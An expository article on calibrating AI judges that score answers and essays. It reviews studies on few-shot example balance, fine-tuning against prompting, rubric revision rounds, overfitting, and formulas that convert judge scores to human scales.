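A judge can copy the proportion of high and low scores in its examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which decided whether an AI answer to a question about a video matched the reference answer. The researchers changed the four examples in the prompt, each with a "yes" or "no" verdict, but kept the same 200 answers from each of two datasets. The table shows how many answers the judge accepted.

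| "Yes" verdicts among the four examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three positive examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected only 7. Three negative examples did not cause a comparable excess of wrong rejections. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to say "yes", so positive examples strengthen that tendency, while negative examples must first overcome it. This is plausible, but the tendency is hard to see in the results, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did.

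Balanced examples kept the judge's acceptance rate close to the human rate but did not make its individual verdicts reliable. With the first balanced set, the judge disagreed with the human verdict on 82 of the 200 NExT-QA answers. Its acceptance rate was still only one point too low, because its false acceptances and false rejections almost canceled out.

Only one set in the experiment had mostly positive verdicts, and it also had a different mix of question types, so its particular examples may explain part of the jump. The choice of example mattered in another test, which used one example per prompt. The acceptance rate on the full NExT-QA test set ranged from 53% to 71% across five different examples. The model that answered the questions saw the same example, so some of this variation may come from its answers. With four examples per prompt, the range was about 4 points, excluding the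 mostly positive set. A developer who tests only one set could easily mistake a lucky choice of examples for an improvement.

It is not known whether judges that score on a longer scale respond in the same way. If they do, the usual advice to cover every score level has a drawback. Two examples per level show what each score looks like but may also suggest that all scores are equally common. If most real essays deserve a 3 or a 4, the judge could then give too many 1s and 6s.

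Thelwall and Mohammadi (2026), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, used one example per grade to score research articles, which British assessors grade from one to four stars. They reasoned that examples of only the lowest and highest grades would not help a judge separate three stars from four, the two most common grades, and that examples of only those two would not help it recognize weak articles. They found weak evidence that using one example per grade tended to help, but they did not test the alternatives.

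### Reference scores from the judge itself

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* compares high- and low-quality reference examples, but the judge, GPT-5.4, had scored them itself earlier. It scored four answers to each question from 1 to 10, one at a time, and succeeded if the best answer alone got the highest score. The prompt also included a reference example, which was an answer to a different question, with its score.

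| Reference example | Success with one score per answer | Success with the average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Answer from another category of question | 72.4% | 81.7% |

All four answers to a question appear alongside the same reference, which may make the judge more consistent across calls. But a reference score from the judge cannot correct the judge's own severity. Suppose the judge gives a 6 to answers that people would give an 8. If one of those answers becomes the reference, the prompt repeats the error by showing it with a 6.

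The results fit this explanation. The gains disappeared when the researchers averaged eight scores, which already removes most of the variation between calls. An example from another category worked as well as a good answer from the same category, so the judge was probably not learning what a good answer to that kind of question looks like. Even the largest gain, 2.1 points for a bad answer, was only about the size of the margin of error.

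Telling the judge what to look for helped more. Adding one sentence, such as an instruction to check that each mathematical step is correct, raised success from 71.7% to 74.7% with one score and from 81.5% to 83.6% with eight.

### Clear, borderline and similar examples

Most tests have used clear cases. For example, Huynh and colleagues chose a high example for the separate essay criteria that had top scores on every criterion. Clear examples show what is typical of a level, but they leave the judge to work out where one level ends and the next begins. An example close to the boundary could show this, and a pair on either side of it could do so better.

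Competent raters can disagree about a borderline response, so a single rater's score could teach the judge the wrong boundary. Borderline examples should therefore have a consensus score and an explanation, as they do in human training materials.

Even an explanation may not be enough. Hardy describes a question asking students to name a character trait of Rose, a girl in a story. Some answered "frustrated", which is a feeling, or "helping", which is an action. Human raters had no trouble telling these from traits, but language models often accepted them. Hardy reports informally that more detailed instructions on this made little difference.

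Examples are probably most useful when they answer the same question as the response being scored. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) cites a comparison of seven ways to choose examples for a judge that decides whether documents are relevant to a search query. Using many examples from the same query was the most reliable. That comparison used a single small Llama model, but Huynh and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their essay examples, which answered the same task as the essay being scored, helped GPT-4o. Their examples for yes/no questions about instructions came from other instructions and made no significant difference.

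The drawback is that people must score some responses to every new question. Saha and colleagues considered this impractical for a large collection of queries, so they used the same six examples for every query. They asked models to mark the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles and compared three sets of examples.

As with the yes/no verdicts, the choice of example set affected how leniently GPT-4.1 mini marked the text as well as how accurately. On one collection, with long articles as examples, it found 84% of the text that people had marked, but only 53% of what it marked was relevant. With very short articles, the figures were 75% and 61%.

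### Order and reasons

The order of the examples can also affect leniency, as Kubesch and colleagues found when they reversed their practice texts. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which order alone changed older models' accuracy on classification tasks by up to 30 percentage points.

One remedy is to vary the examples between calls and average the scores. Thelwall and Mohammadi prepared two example articles for each grade and picked one from each pair at random for each prompt, so an article scored five times was usually scored with five different combinations. Repeating one fixed prompt would reduce random variation but keep any error that its examples cause. Shuffling the order of the examples as well should reduce order effects in the same way.

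It is less clear whether examples should come with reasons for their scores. In the comparison of long and short sets, GPT-4o did slightly better with more examples on the two tasks where the examples included reasons, and slightly worse on the task where they did not. Reasons may have made the extra examples more useful, but task 6 also had its own rubric, which could explain the difference. GPT-4o still improved with the examples for separate criteria, which had no reasons, so reasons are not essential. A proper test would compare the same examples with and without reasons.

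### Training on human scores

Developers with many scored responses can fine-tune a model instead, which means adjusting its weights. The model predicts a score for each training response, and a program changes the weights slightly to reduce the difference from the human score. Training often goes through all the responses several times. Developers test the model on a separate set of scored responses to see when further training no longer helps.

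*Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning on ten science and reading questions for American schoolchildren. Students answered in a few sentences, and human raters scored each answer on a three- or four-level scale.

| Method | Human scores used for each question | Average QWK |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a rubric and examples | 30 or 40 in each prompt | 0.63 |
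| AnalyticScore with GPT-4.1 mini | About 1,000–1,450 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | About 1,000–1,450 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with a rubric | About 1,000–1,450 | 0.78 |
| Two human raters | | 0.88 |

After training, BERT, a small language model from before the chatbot era, agreed with human raters more closely than GPT-4.1 did with examples. The fine-tuned Llama model beat GPT-4.1 by at least 0.07 on all ten questions. Its largest lead was on the question about Rose, where it scored 0.72 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.34. Without that question, its average lead falls from about 0.15 to 0.12. Huynh and colleagues cite a similar result for essays, in which fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B did better than GPT-4 with a rubric and examples.

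Part of the gap may exist because the fine-tuned models could learn how often each score occurs, while GPT-4.1 saw ten examples of every score, however rare. A higher QWK could reflect this, better judgment of quality, or both. GPT-4.1 is also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might do better with the same examples.

Human scores can also improve a judge without changing the language model's weights. AnalyticScore, which Kim and colleagues built, has a language model list 15 statements that are common in students' answers, such as "Pythons are generalists". A second model checks whether each new answer contains a direct paraphrase of each statement, a partial one or none. A regression fitted on human scores then adds up the evidence:

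η = w₁(f₁) + w₂(f₂) + … + w₁₅(f₁₅)

Here fᵢ is the result of the check for statement i, and wᵢ(fᵢ) is the weight that the regression gives to that result. Comparing the total, η, with fitted thresholds gives the score. If the thresholds were 1 and 2.5, an answer with a total of 1.8 would get the middle of three scores.

Neither language model receives human scores, so an unbalanced set of scored examples cannot bias them. A person can also check which statements counted and correct mistakes. This makes AnalyticScore easier to audit than a fine-tuned model, though its QWK is about 0.06 lower than that of the best fine-tuned model.

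Hardy's meta-analysis covers 890 QWK results, including those of Kim and colleagues, from eight studies of the same ten questions. In the four studies that only fine-tuned models, the median QWK ranged from 0.69 to 0.76. In the two that only used prompts, the medians were 0.45 and 0.63. Published results may overstate how well both methods work. Of 75 papers that had tested such models on these questions, 65 did not report QWK for all ten, and Hardy suspects that many left out poor results.

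Hardy attributes much of the weakness to the way GPT-style models learn to predict each word from only the words before it, whereas BERT-style models learn from the words on both sides. In Hardy's statistical model, GPT-style models agreed with human raters much less. The estimated effect would lower a QWK of 0.75 to about 0.52, though Hardy advises relying only on the direction of the estimate.

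The training method is a more convincing explanation. Researchers had fine-tuned all the BERT-style models in the data but had only prompted most of the GPT-style ones, so the effects of training method and model type are hard to separate. In Kim and colleagues' test, fine-tuned Llama, a GPT-style model, did at least as well as BERT.

The meta-analysis also found that models did worse on reading questions than on science questions. How closely human raters agreed on a question did not predict how well models would score it. The question about Rose is an extreme case, since human raters agreed on it more than on any other. So a developer cannot assume that a few examples will be enough just because people find a question easy to score.

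Fine-tuning makes most sense for a question that thousands of students will answer, because the work of scoring the training responses is spread over many uses. Hardy notes that fine-tuned models often do not transfer to other types of question, so a new question may need a new training set. A handful of examples is more practical for a question that few people will answer or that changes often. These studies do not show how many scored responses fine-tuning needs to outperform examples, because they leave a wide gap between 40 and 1,000.

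More scores will not help much if those scores measure quality poorly. Thelwall and Mohammadi cite a study of 15,000 biomedical articles that used an indirect measure of quality instead of expert scores. The researchers tried both examples and fine-tuning, but agreement remained weak, with a kappa of 0.059.

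## Calibration rounds that revise the instructions

A developer with too few human scores to fine-tune a model can still use them to find faults in its instructions. Testing organizations do something similar when they compare a trainee's practice scores with consensus scores and explain the differences. For an AI judge, a calibration round has five steps:

1. The judge scores responses that people have already scored, and gives its reasons.
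2. The developer finds the responses on which the two scores differ.
3. Someone who knows the standard decides whether the judge, the rubric or the human score is at fault.
4. The developer rewords the rubric, adds an exemplar or corrects the human score.
5. The judge scores responses that played no part in the revision, with the old instructions and the new ones.

Published studies often skip the fifth step. Without it, an improvement may apply only to the responses that the developer has already seen.

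### Rewording one score level

Rewording a rubric can make human raters agree more. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes an example from Leacock, Gonzalez and Conarroe (2014). To earn a 3 under the original rubric, a student had to write a "thorough and accurate explanation" and support the argument clearly with two or more details from the reading passage. Under the revised rubric, the student had to include the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind raised agreement by 30% in the best case.

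Suppose a student answers that question in two short sentences that contain the concept and two relevant details. The human score is 3, but the judge gives a 2 because the explanation is not thorough. Both scores are defensible under the original wording, so the developer has to ask the experts what they meant by "thorough".

If they meant only the concept and two details, the error is in the rubric, and the new wording fixes it. If they also wanted the student to explain how the details support the argument, the human score is wrong. The panel should then correct the score and add the requirement to the rubric. If the rubric already had the new wording and the judge still gave a 2, the judge has misapplied a clear rule. The developer could add this answer as an exemplar, with its correct score and the reason for that score.

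The developer then needs fresh answers to the same question, including some that might expose a fault in the new rule. A student could copy two details from the passage without understanding them, and a judge that counts details might give that answer a 3. Higher agreement means little if the rubric is easier to apply because it now measures something simpler. The Center for Assessment reports that Leacock's change did not reduce validity, but another rewording might.

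### Finding the fault

The judge's reasons often show what kind of correction it needs. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a judge sometimes named the key error in a student's mathematics and still gave too many points. It needed a rule for how many points to deduct for the error. Telling it to look harder for errors would not help, because it had already found the key one.

Some faults don't come from the rubric. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o scored the parts of an essay separately, then added the scores up to 4.60 instead of 4.80. Ordinary software can do the addition. Another model, o1, differed from the human grader on only one item per essay, and its interpretation looked reasonable each time, so the human scores may have been wrong.

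When the rubric is at fault, the developer still has to identify the flaw. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) distinguishes criteria that are too broad, concerns the rubric omits, unclear conditions for applying a criterion, and redundant criteria. The word "thorough" in Leacock's example is too broad, and the missing points rule in the mathematics example is an omission.

Asking a stronger model to settle disagreements does not work well. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a sample of 40 proofs on which a panel of AI judges and a human grader disagreed about whether the proof should pass. GPT-5.5 was not told who had given which verdict, and it agreed with the judges on 18 and with the human on 22. Some cases depended on whether a student may cite a well-known theorem without proving it. The people responsible for the standard should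 decide that, and their decision belongs in the rubric.

A wrong human score can do more damage in a calibration round than in an accuracy test, because the developer may change good instructions to match it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a program that revised the instructions of a contract-checking system. A software bug had reversed some of the human verdicts, so the system's correct warnings about missing tax clauses counted as errors. The program stopped these warnings by deleting the tax rules from the instructions.

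### Three studies of guided revision

*Calibrating Generative AI for Second Language Writing Assessment* (Farzi, 2024) reports one of the largest improvements. Farzi had ChatGPT 3.5 score 60 essays by 30 English learners on four criteria, and compared its scores with those of one experienced rater, who also taught the students.

When given only the rubric, the model penalized small language errors heavily, even in well-argued essays. Farzi then told it to penalize minor errors only lightly if the meaning was clear, and to give equal weight to organization and argument. The final prompt also contained examples of high, middle and low performance on each criterion.

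| Instructions | Cohen's kappa | Correlation | Average difference from human total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.52 | 0.76 | −2.45 |
| Clarified rubric | 0.71 | 0.85 | −1.70 |
| Clarified rubric and examples | 0.89 | 0.94 | −0.95 |

The rise in correlation suggests that the model ranked the essays better and did not just become less severe. However, Farzi used the same 60 essays at every stage and wrote the clarifications after seeing how the model had scored them. The results therefore do not show how well the model would score new essays with the final prompt, or whether its scores would agree with a different rater's.

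The figures for the final stage are also inconsistent, so at least one is probably wrong. Farzi gives a t statistic of 1.02 for the average difference of 0.95 points. With 60 essays, this implies that the differences between the model's and the rater's totals had a standard deviation of about 7.2 points, twice the 3.6 at the first stage. Four criteria scored from 1 to 5 give totals from 4 to 20, so such large differences are practically impossible alongside a correlation of 0.94. If the standard deviation had stayed at 3.6, t would have been about 2.0, which is borderline. Farzi's conclusion that the remaining severity was not statistically significant is therefore doubtful.

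Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) tested their judge on unseen responses in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*. GPT-4o rated surgeons' spoken comments to trainees from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as clarity and urgency. Two people with surgical knowledge first rated 30 practice comments without seeing the model's scores, and discussed any comment on which they differed by two or more points. If their independent scores agreed with each other but not with the model's, the researchers added the comment to the rubric as an example. They added at most two new examples for each score level the rubric described.

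This is a sensible way to choose exemplars, because two people are less likely to both make a mistake than one person is to make it alone. On 30 new comments, the model's QWK with the average human score ranged from 0.54 for timeliness to 0.79 for actionability, while the two people's QWK with each other ranged from 0.44 to 0.79.

But Kocielnik and colleagues did not test the model without the new exemplars, so the improvement from the calibration round is unknown. They also chose test comments from across the scale, which tends to give a higher QWK than an ordinary sample. The estimates are rough because there were only 30 comments. For example, the 95% confidence interval for timeliness runs from 0.32 to 0.76.

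In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, presented at the American Educational Research Association's 2026 meeting, GPT-4o scored school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. Kappa was between 0.73 and 0.75 in three batches scored with a rubric, exemplars and human oversight. It fell to −0.05, no better than chance, when the researchers removed the context from the prompts and stopped overseeing the scoring. Because they made both changes together, either could have caused the drop. The model may have needed the context to understand the answers, or people may have been catching errors that it would otherwise have repeated.

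### Letting a model rewrite the rubric

A model can also revise its own rubric, which makes it practical to run many rounds. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) gave each model 100 human-scored essays to learn from and another 100 for choosing between rubrics. In each of ten rounds, the model scored ten essays from the first set, compared its scores and reasons with the human scores, and wrote a new rubric. A program kept the new rubric only if it raised QWK on the second set. The final test used a third set of essays.

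| Starting rubric | ASAP: QWK before → after | TOEFL11: QWK before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.26 → 0.46 | 0.58 → 0.56 |
| Simplified | 0.33 → 0.41 | 0.59 → 0.58 |
| One sentence giving the scale | 0.17 → 0.48 | 0.57 → 0.64 |

The gains on ASAP are large and were measured on unseen essays, so the models did not just fit the rubric to the essays they learned from. On TOEFL11, a collection of essays by English learners, only the one-sentence rubric improved. Of the five models tested, revision helped four on ASAP but only two on TOEFL11.

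The revised rubrics contained explicit rules that tied particular scores to particular essay features. Leacock similarly replaced "thorough" with a list of required contents. But Harada and colleagues used only QWK to choose and test the rubrics. Since judges without exemplars usually score ASAP essays too low, the new rules may have corrected the judges' severity more than their ranking of the essays.

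Wahi had less success with rewording. An AI judge rated the quality of code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5, and with the original rubric its scores exactly matched the reference scores for 25 of them. After each of four rounds of changes, which included stricter definitions and limits on the score for code with known defects, it matched between 23 and 25. The only change in the sixth version was to make the judge write its reasons before its score, and it matched 28.

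Wahi concludes that a fixed order of output works better than advice in a rubric. The evidence is thin, because the best version matched the reference scores on only three more directories than the original did. People had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to their scores had scored the rest, so most of the test measured agreement with that model.

Rewording the rubric can also fail because the judge's verdict depends little on it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for health conversations and left the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, though the researchers checked them by hand. Developers can run the same test on their own judge before spending time on smaller wording changes.

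### No best prompt for every judge

A revision that helps one judge may not help another. Huynh and colleagues found this when they scored essay criteria in separate calls, which helped Llama on most tasks but not GPT-4o. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, tested the question more systematically with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model scored 153 psychology essays from three British universities with 27 prompts, which combined three options for each of three elements:

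- **Criteria:** none, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- **Information about marks:** none, the usual distribution of grades, or that distribution plus a warning that language models tend to compress the scale.
- **Method:** a direct mark, separate evaluations of content, evidence and clarity before an overall mark, or a choice of grade band followed by a mark within it.

The choice of criteria explained 57% of the variation in error between Gemini's prompts but had no significant effect for GPT or Claude. The scoring method explained 35% of the variation for GPT and 32% for Claude. Information about marks had a significant effect only for Claude, where it explained 24%. These estimates are rough, but they do not support using the same prompt design for all three models.

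The table compares the best and worst combinations of model and prompt with a rule that gives every essay the average human mark. The comparison uses root mean squared error, which is like the average error but gives large errors more weight.

| University | Best combination | Average mark for every essay | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 | 6.95 | 10.94 |
| B | 9.74 | 11.44 | 13.89 |
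| C | 6.40 | 7.02 | 10.19 |

The best prompt also differed between universities. It included the full rubric at university A and no criteria at university C. At university B, the best and worst prompts both included the full rubric but differed in the model and in the settings for the other elements.

Corsi and colleagues conclude that a bad prompt destroys information about quality that the simple rule would preserve. That does not follow, because the simple rule contains no information about which essays are better, and the error figures do not separate severity from poor ranking. A severe judge, like judge A in the first section, could rank the essays perfectly and still have a large error.

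The best results are probably also too optimistic, since each is the lowest error among 81 combinations tested on about 50 essays. Even so, their squared error is only 17% to 29% lower than the simple rule's. Corsi and colleagues have set aside another 611 essays to test whether the chosen prompts work on new writing, but have not yet used them.

### The length of the scale

The scoring range is also part of a judge's instructions. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, including tests of summaries, chatbot answers and offensive language. The researchers measured agreement between the average student score and the average model score with an intraclass correlation, which, like QWK, falls when two sets of scores differ in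 level or spread. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

The 0–5 scale did best on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–100 scale was better for judging whether two sentences mean the same, and 0–10 was better for chatbot answers. With 25 items from each benchmark, some of these differences may be due to chance. The students also agreed with each other slightly less on the 0–10 scale, so its lower result may not be due only to the models.

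Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a judge could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 37 out of 50. Their study therefore compares the ranges of the scales, not how many score levels each has. An older study from 2024, cited in *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), is more relevant to the number of levels. GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but its scores separated only three levels of quality by human standards: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. Adding levels to a scale does not by itself make a judge more precise, though newer models may distinguish more levels than GPT-4 did.

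When human scores already exist, keeping their scale is simplest because the rubric and exemplars describe its levels. A developer who prefers another range would have to convert the results and show that the change improves agreement.

### Overfitting to the calibration set

A revised prompt overfits when it fits peculiarities of the calibration set that other responses don't have. Suppose three of the 20 essays in the set mention a personal experience and happen to have low human scores. A rule that penalizes mentioning personal experience would improve the judge's agreement with human scores on those three essays but could reduce it on others.

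Wahi tuned a judge on 15 code directories until it matched the reference scores on 80% of them. With the same prompt, the judge matched the scores on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of the drop may be because people had scored the 15 and a model had scored the rest. Either way, 15 cases are too few to show reliable progress, since one more match raises agreement by almost 7 percentage points.

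A prompt can also fit the mix of scores in the calibration set. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revised the prompts of two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4, while the judges scored streams of 500 turns from online shopping chats. In one type of stream, the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The table compares the average error of the four setups that changed only the rubric with that of the original prompt.

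| Part of the stream | Error compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Just before the change | 52–59% lower |
| Just after the change | From 1% lower to 12% higher |
| After the last revision | 25–39% lower |

The judges may have learned from the rewritten rubrics where scores usually fell in the first part of the stream. Kleinkop and colleagues consider their results consistent with this kind of specialization but do not claim to have proved it. One setup that chose exemplars for Gemma instead of rewriting its rubric kept its error about 40% below the original both before and after the change. A smaller version of that method helped GPT-5.4-nano much less, so exemplars are not reliable protection either.

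Harada and colleagues used separate sets for learning, choosing and testing, which is a better protection. If a developer reads the errors on the test set and then revises the prompt, that set becomes another practice set, and the next test needs new responses.

### When the human standard changes

A calibration round can change the human standard as well as the judge. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift," in which people refine their criteria as they grade model outputs, so they may need to regrade earlier ones. The new criteria may be better, because real responses reveal cases that nobody had considered. But they may also overfit to the particular outputs that people happened to see, a concern that *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises.

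Reviewing only the disagreements makes the judge look better even if nobody changes it. In the study of mathematical proofs, the judges and the human grader disagreed on 121 of 1,000 cases. If the grader reviewed all 121 and switched to the judges' side as often as GPT-5.5 did for each kind of disagreement, agreement would rise from 88% to about 94%. Some of the new human verdicts might well be right, but the review would miss cases where the grader and the judges made the same mistake. The panel should therefore also review a random sample of agreements, without seeing the judge's scores.

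People can measure a change in their scoring standard by rescoring some of the same responses later. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) did this with research ideas that people rated in two waves. For each person, the researchers calculated how much the ratings of a fixed set of ideas had changed and subtracted that amount from the person's later ratings of new ideas. NAEP's trend scoring uses old responses for a similar purpose. If a panel changes its standard during a calibration round, it should rescore the whole test set, and the developer should compare the old and new prompts against those new scores. Otherwise, the judge can appear to have improved when only the panel's standard has changed.

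## Converting a judge's scores with a human-scored set

Once the prompt is settled, a developer can correct the judge's scores without changing the judge. The judge scores a set of responses that people have already scored, and the developer fits a formula that turns the judge's scores into estimates of human scores. This conversion takes almost no compute. It can correct severity and compression, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate at picking the better of two responses.

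### Four formulas applied to five essays

Suppose people and a judge have scored the same five essays out of 20. The human mean is 15 and the judge's mean is 11, so the judge is severe by 4 points. It also compresses the scale, since its standard deviation is 1.41 and the human one is 2.83. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. Four common conversions are:

- **Mean offset:** judge score + (human mean − judge mean)
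- **Linear equating:** human mean + (SDₕ / SDⱼ) × (judge score − judge mean)
- **Regression:** human mean + r × (SDₕ / SDⱼ) × (judge score − judge mean)
- **Equipercentile matching:** Fₕ⁻¹(Fⱼ(judge score))

SDₕ and SDⱼ are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores, and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Fⱼ gives the share of judge scores at or below a given score, and Fₕ⁻¹ returns the human score with the same share of human scores at or below it.

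| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 17 | 2.83 | |
| Judge | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 1.41 | 4.43 |
| Mean offset | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Linear equating | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| Regression | 11.8 | 13.4 | 15 | 16.6 | 18.2 | 2.26 | 1.70 |
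| Equipercentile | 10 | 14 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

The judge gave essay 2 a 10, its second-lowest score and 1 point below its mean. The offset adds 4 and gives 14. Linear equating doubles the distance from the mean, which puts the essay 2 points below the human mean of 15, at 13. Regression multiplies the distance by 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, and gives 13.4. Equipercentile matching replaces the judge's second-lowest score with the second-lowest human score, 14.

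Equipercentile matching has the smallest error here, but it only assigns the five human scores in the judge's order, so that error is weak evidence of how well it would convert scores for new essays. With so few scores, it also provides no clear conversion for a judge score of 8, which is below every judge score in the set. Linear equating can convert any score, but some results fall outside the scale. It would turn a judge score of 14 into 21 out of 20, so the developer has to cap the results.

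### Restoring the spread or reducing the error

Linear equating and regression differ only in that regression multiplies the slope by r, the correlation between judge and human scores. Equating converts a score one standard deviation above the judge's mean to one standard deviation above the human mean, so the converted scores have the same spread as the human scores. But when the correlation is 0.8, essays that far above the judge's mean are on average only 0.8 standard deviations above the human mean, because some of them got a high judge score by mistake. Regression predicts that average, so it pulls every estimate toward the human mean. With a correlation of 0, it would give every essay the human mean.

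If the means match, the two errors are:

- **Regression:** SDₕ × √(1 − r²)
- **Linear equating:** SDₕ × √(2 × (1 − r))

Of all straight-line conversions, regression has the smallest squared error and linear equating has the highest QWK. Linear equating matches the level and spread of the human scores exactly, which makes QWK equal to r. In the example, its QWK is 0.80, compared with 0.78 for regression. A developer's choice of statistic can therefore change which conversion ranks best.

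The choice of conversion method should depend on how people will use the scores. Regression suits estimating one student's score, but it works poorly for counting how many students reached the top grade because it moves the scores of the best and worst essays toward the middle.

*Quantiles, Not Points* shows the same trade-off with real judges on five datasets, all scored from 1 to 5. Regression reduced the median error by 28%, but reduced the distance between the judge and human score distributions by less than 1%. A version of equipercentile matching that updates after each new human score reduced the median error by 31% and the distance by 28%.

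Every method did badly on one of the five datasets, BiGGen Bench, in which each question has its own rubric. A single formula cannot correct a judge that is severe under one rubric and lenient under another, so each rubric needs its own conversion.

### Why the order stays wrong

People scored essay 2 higher than essay 3, but the judge did the opposite. All four conversions repeat the judge's mistake because they always turn a higher judge score into a higher converted score. Isotonic regression finds the conversion with the smallest squared error among all those that never decrease. For these essays it gives 10, 15, 15, 17.5 and 17.5, so essays 2 and 3 tie, which is the closest such a conversion can get to the human order.

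A formula that converted the judge's 10 to 16 and its 11 to 14 would fit these two essays. But it would give lower converted scores to essays the judge scores higher, which is unlikely to be right for other essays with those scores.

Correcting the order of a judge's scores requires information that the scores don't contain. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a correction for judges that choose between two answers, which can use a numerical representation of the text as well as the judge's confidence. It can learn, for example, that the judge is overconfident when one answer is much longer. Two pairs of answers with the same confidence can therefore get different corrections, so the method can change which answer wins.

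### Sunkavalli's test on new essays

Sunkavalli tested conversions on the ENEM essays in an exploratory analysis added after the main study. For each of 200 random splits, the program fitted conversions on 100 human-scored essays and applied them to 400 others. The errors below are root mean squared errors in points out of 1,000, averaged over the judges. The last two columns show shares of all essays for Nova Lite alone, with a pass mark of 600.

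| Conversion | Error | Wrongful fails | Wrongful passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The offset removed much of the error, but more than half remained. Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of equipercentile matching to overfitting, but the error added by restoring the full human spread is enough to explain it. The human standard deviation was about 180 points, and the judges' average correlation with human scores was about 0.52. By the formulas above, any conversion that restores the spread should have an error of about 177, and regression about 154. These almost exactly match the table's errors for equipercentile matching and "linear equating" respectively, so the "linear equating" was probably a regression.

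Using more than 10 human-scored essays to estimate the offset reduced the error only slightly, from 167 points with 10 essays to 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. An offset estimated from 10 essays is typically wrong by about 160 / √10, or 51 points, but this adds little to an already large error, since √(160² + 51²) is only 168. These figures understate the risk of using a small set, because a 51-point mistake in the offset moves every student's score in the same direction and can change the pass rate considerably.

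At the pass mark, the offset cut Nova Lite's wrong decisions from 57% of essays to 26%, but it also raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. This trade-off is unavoidable because a conversion that keeps the scores in the same order has the same effect on passing as moving the pass mark on the judge's own scale. Nova Lite scored essays 148 points too low, so adding 148 to every score and requiring 600 is the same as requiring 452 before the conversion. The lower mark passes some good essays that would have failed, but also some weak ones. Equipercentile matching made wrongful passes and wrongful fails equally common because it passes about as many essays as people do.

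Some of the 26% may be mistakes in the human scores, since each ENEM essay has only one human score. Still, Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges is fit to make pass/fail decisions alone, even after conversion. Trained people can be much more consistent. On one set of ASAP essays, with one trained rater's scores as the standard, the other rater wrongly failed 4% of all essays. Before conversion, the judges wrongly failed 11% to 86% of them.

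### Straight lines and flexible curves

A straight line cannot correct a judge whose severity varies unevenly along the scale. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared a linear correction with a flexible one, in which a small neural network learns a smooth curve. It tested both on the same 200 responses, scored from 1 to 5.

| Correction | Labeled responses | Average error | Pearson correlation | Mismatch in distribution |
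|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Flexible | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Flexible | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

The linear correction barely improved with more than 100 labels. Over 50 repetitions with new random data, its average error was 0.387 with 100 labels and 0.384 with 1,500. The flexible correction kept improving with more labels, but Morandi ran it only once at each size, so its small lead at 100 labels may be due to chance.

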